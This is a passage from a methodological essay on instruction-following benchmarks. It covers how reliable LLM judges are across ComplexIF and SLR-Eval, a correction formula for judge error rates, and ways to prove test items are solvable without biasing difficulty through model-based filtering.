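On ComplexIF's rubric split, changing the judge changed the models' scores but barely changed their rankings. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B graded the same answers from 14 models. The average prompt-level pass rate was 68.1% with Claude as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores averaged 7.1 points and was at most 8.7. The rankings had correlations of at least 0.97.

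On single rubric items, two judges gave the same verdict 93% to 95% of the time. But each judge passed about 90% of the items, so two judges passing items at random at that rate would still agree on about 85% of them. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was therefore only 0.53 to 0.64. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of items, which would explain the stable rankings.

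GPT-OSS, which was also one of the 14 models, scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than the other judges did. But it also scored other weak models higher by a similar amount, so Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that it favoured its own answers.

Averaging several judges reduces random errors but not the ones they share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that agreement among language models doesn't imply agreement with people. On questions about culture, five judges reached 88% of the level of agreement between people on a criterion that a grader could verify, but 58% and 66% on two subjective criteria.

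With good criteria, LLM judges can agree with people as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design software specifications, two people and several LLM judges decided whether 28 answers met a total of 852 criteria. The people agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single LLM verdict agreed with a person's on 89.9%. A majority vote of nine LLM verdicts agreed with one person on 92.4% and with the other on 89.7%.

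The way a test uses its judge also matters. Most of the general models that Wen and colleagues tested ranked answers better when they checked a list of constraints than when they compared whole answers. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.42 to 0.48, but using more than seven verdicts did not help further. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.28.

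A structural test should therefore leave to a judge only what a program can't check. In the expense claim, that would be the tact of the note, while the amounts and the route stay with the program. People should also grade a sample of the flat answers and a sample of the structured ones, so that the designers can estimate $s$ and $t$ for each version. From these and the reported rate, they can work out the true one:

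$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} - (1 - t)}{s + t - 1}$$

The correction also magnifies random errors, and it fails completely for a judge so poor that $s + t$ is close to 1.

### Showing that an item has a solution

If no answer can satisfy an item, we learn nothing about a model when it fails. The simplest way to prove that an item can be satisfied is to write a reference answer that passes all the checks. For the expense claim, the designer works out the amounts before writing the request, so a correct answer exists from the start.

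When a program assembles test items from many constraints, writing each reference answer by hand takes too long. Designers instead rely on rules that reject impossible combinations, as Harada and colleagues did for ManyIFEval. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* also adjusts the numbers, so that a request for three paragraphs can't come with a limit below 30 words.

*IFHierBench* keeps a lower and an upper bound for the number of characters, words, sentences and paragraphs in each part of an answer. A headline that must contain "report" and "policy" needs at least 13 characters, including the space, so *IFHierBench* would reject a limit of 10. It also links the bounds, for example by assuming that a text has between three and eight characters per word. These rules find many contradictions, but a combination that passes may still be impossible because of a conflict they don't cover.

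ComplexIF instead relies on its filter, which keeps only items that a strong model has solved. When a program checks the answer, a success proves that the item can be solved, as long as the checker stays the same. After Xu and colleagues updated their checker, the stored answers to three tasks no longer passed. For rubric items, the proof depends on how reliable the judge is.

This filter also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for the models that apply it. Before Xu and colleagues rebalanced the set, about 65% of the remaining tasks had a single constraint. The choice of filtering model also affects difficulty. Of the 14 models, 13 scored higher on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and solved than on GPT-5.4's, by up to 12 points. A benchmark built this way can't contain tasks that the best available model couldn't solve, so it may become too easy within months.

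In a test of structure, such a filter would make the measured effect too small. In the earlier example, a model has a 30% chance of success on half of the structured items and a 5% chance on the other half, for an average of 17.5%. Because the filter keeps 94% of the first half but only 34% of the second, the model's average on the remaining items would rise to about 23%. If the flat items were easy enough to pass the filter, their average would hardly change, and the test would understate the effect of structure by about 6 points.

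Dropping both versions whenever the structured one fails the filter wouldn't solve this, because the remaining pairs would still be those where structure does the least harm. The designers need proof that an item can be solved, and that proof can't depend on a model's success. A reference answer that a person or program worked out in advance would do. They can then keep an item that every current model fails.
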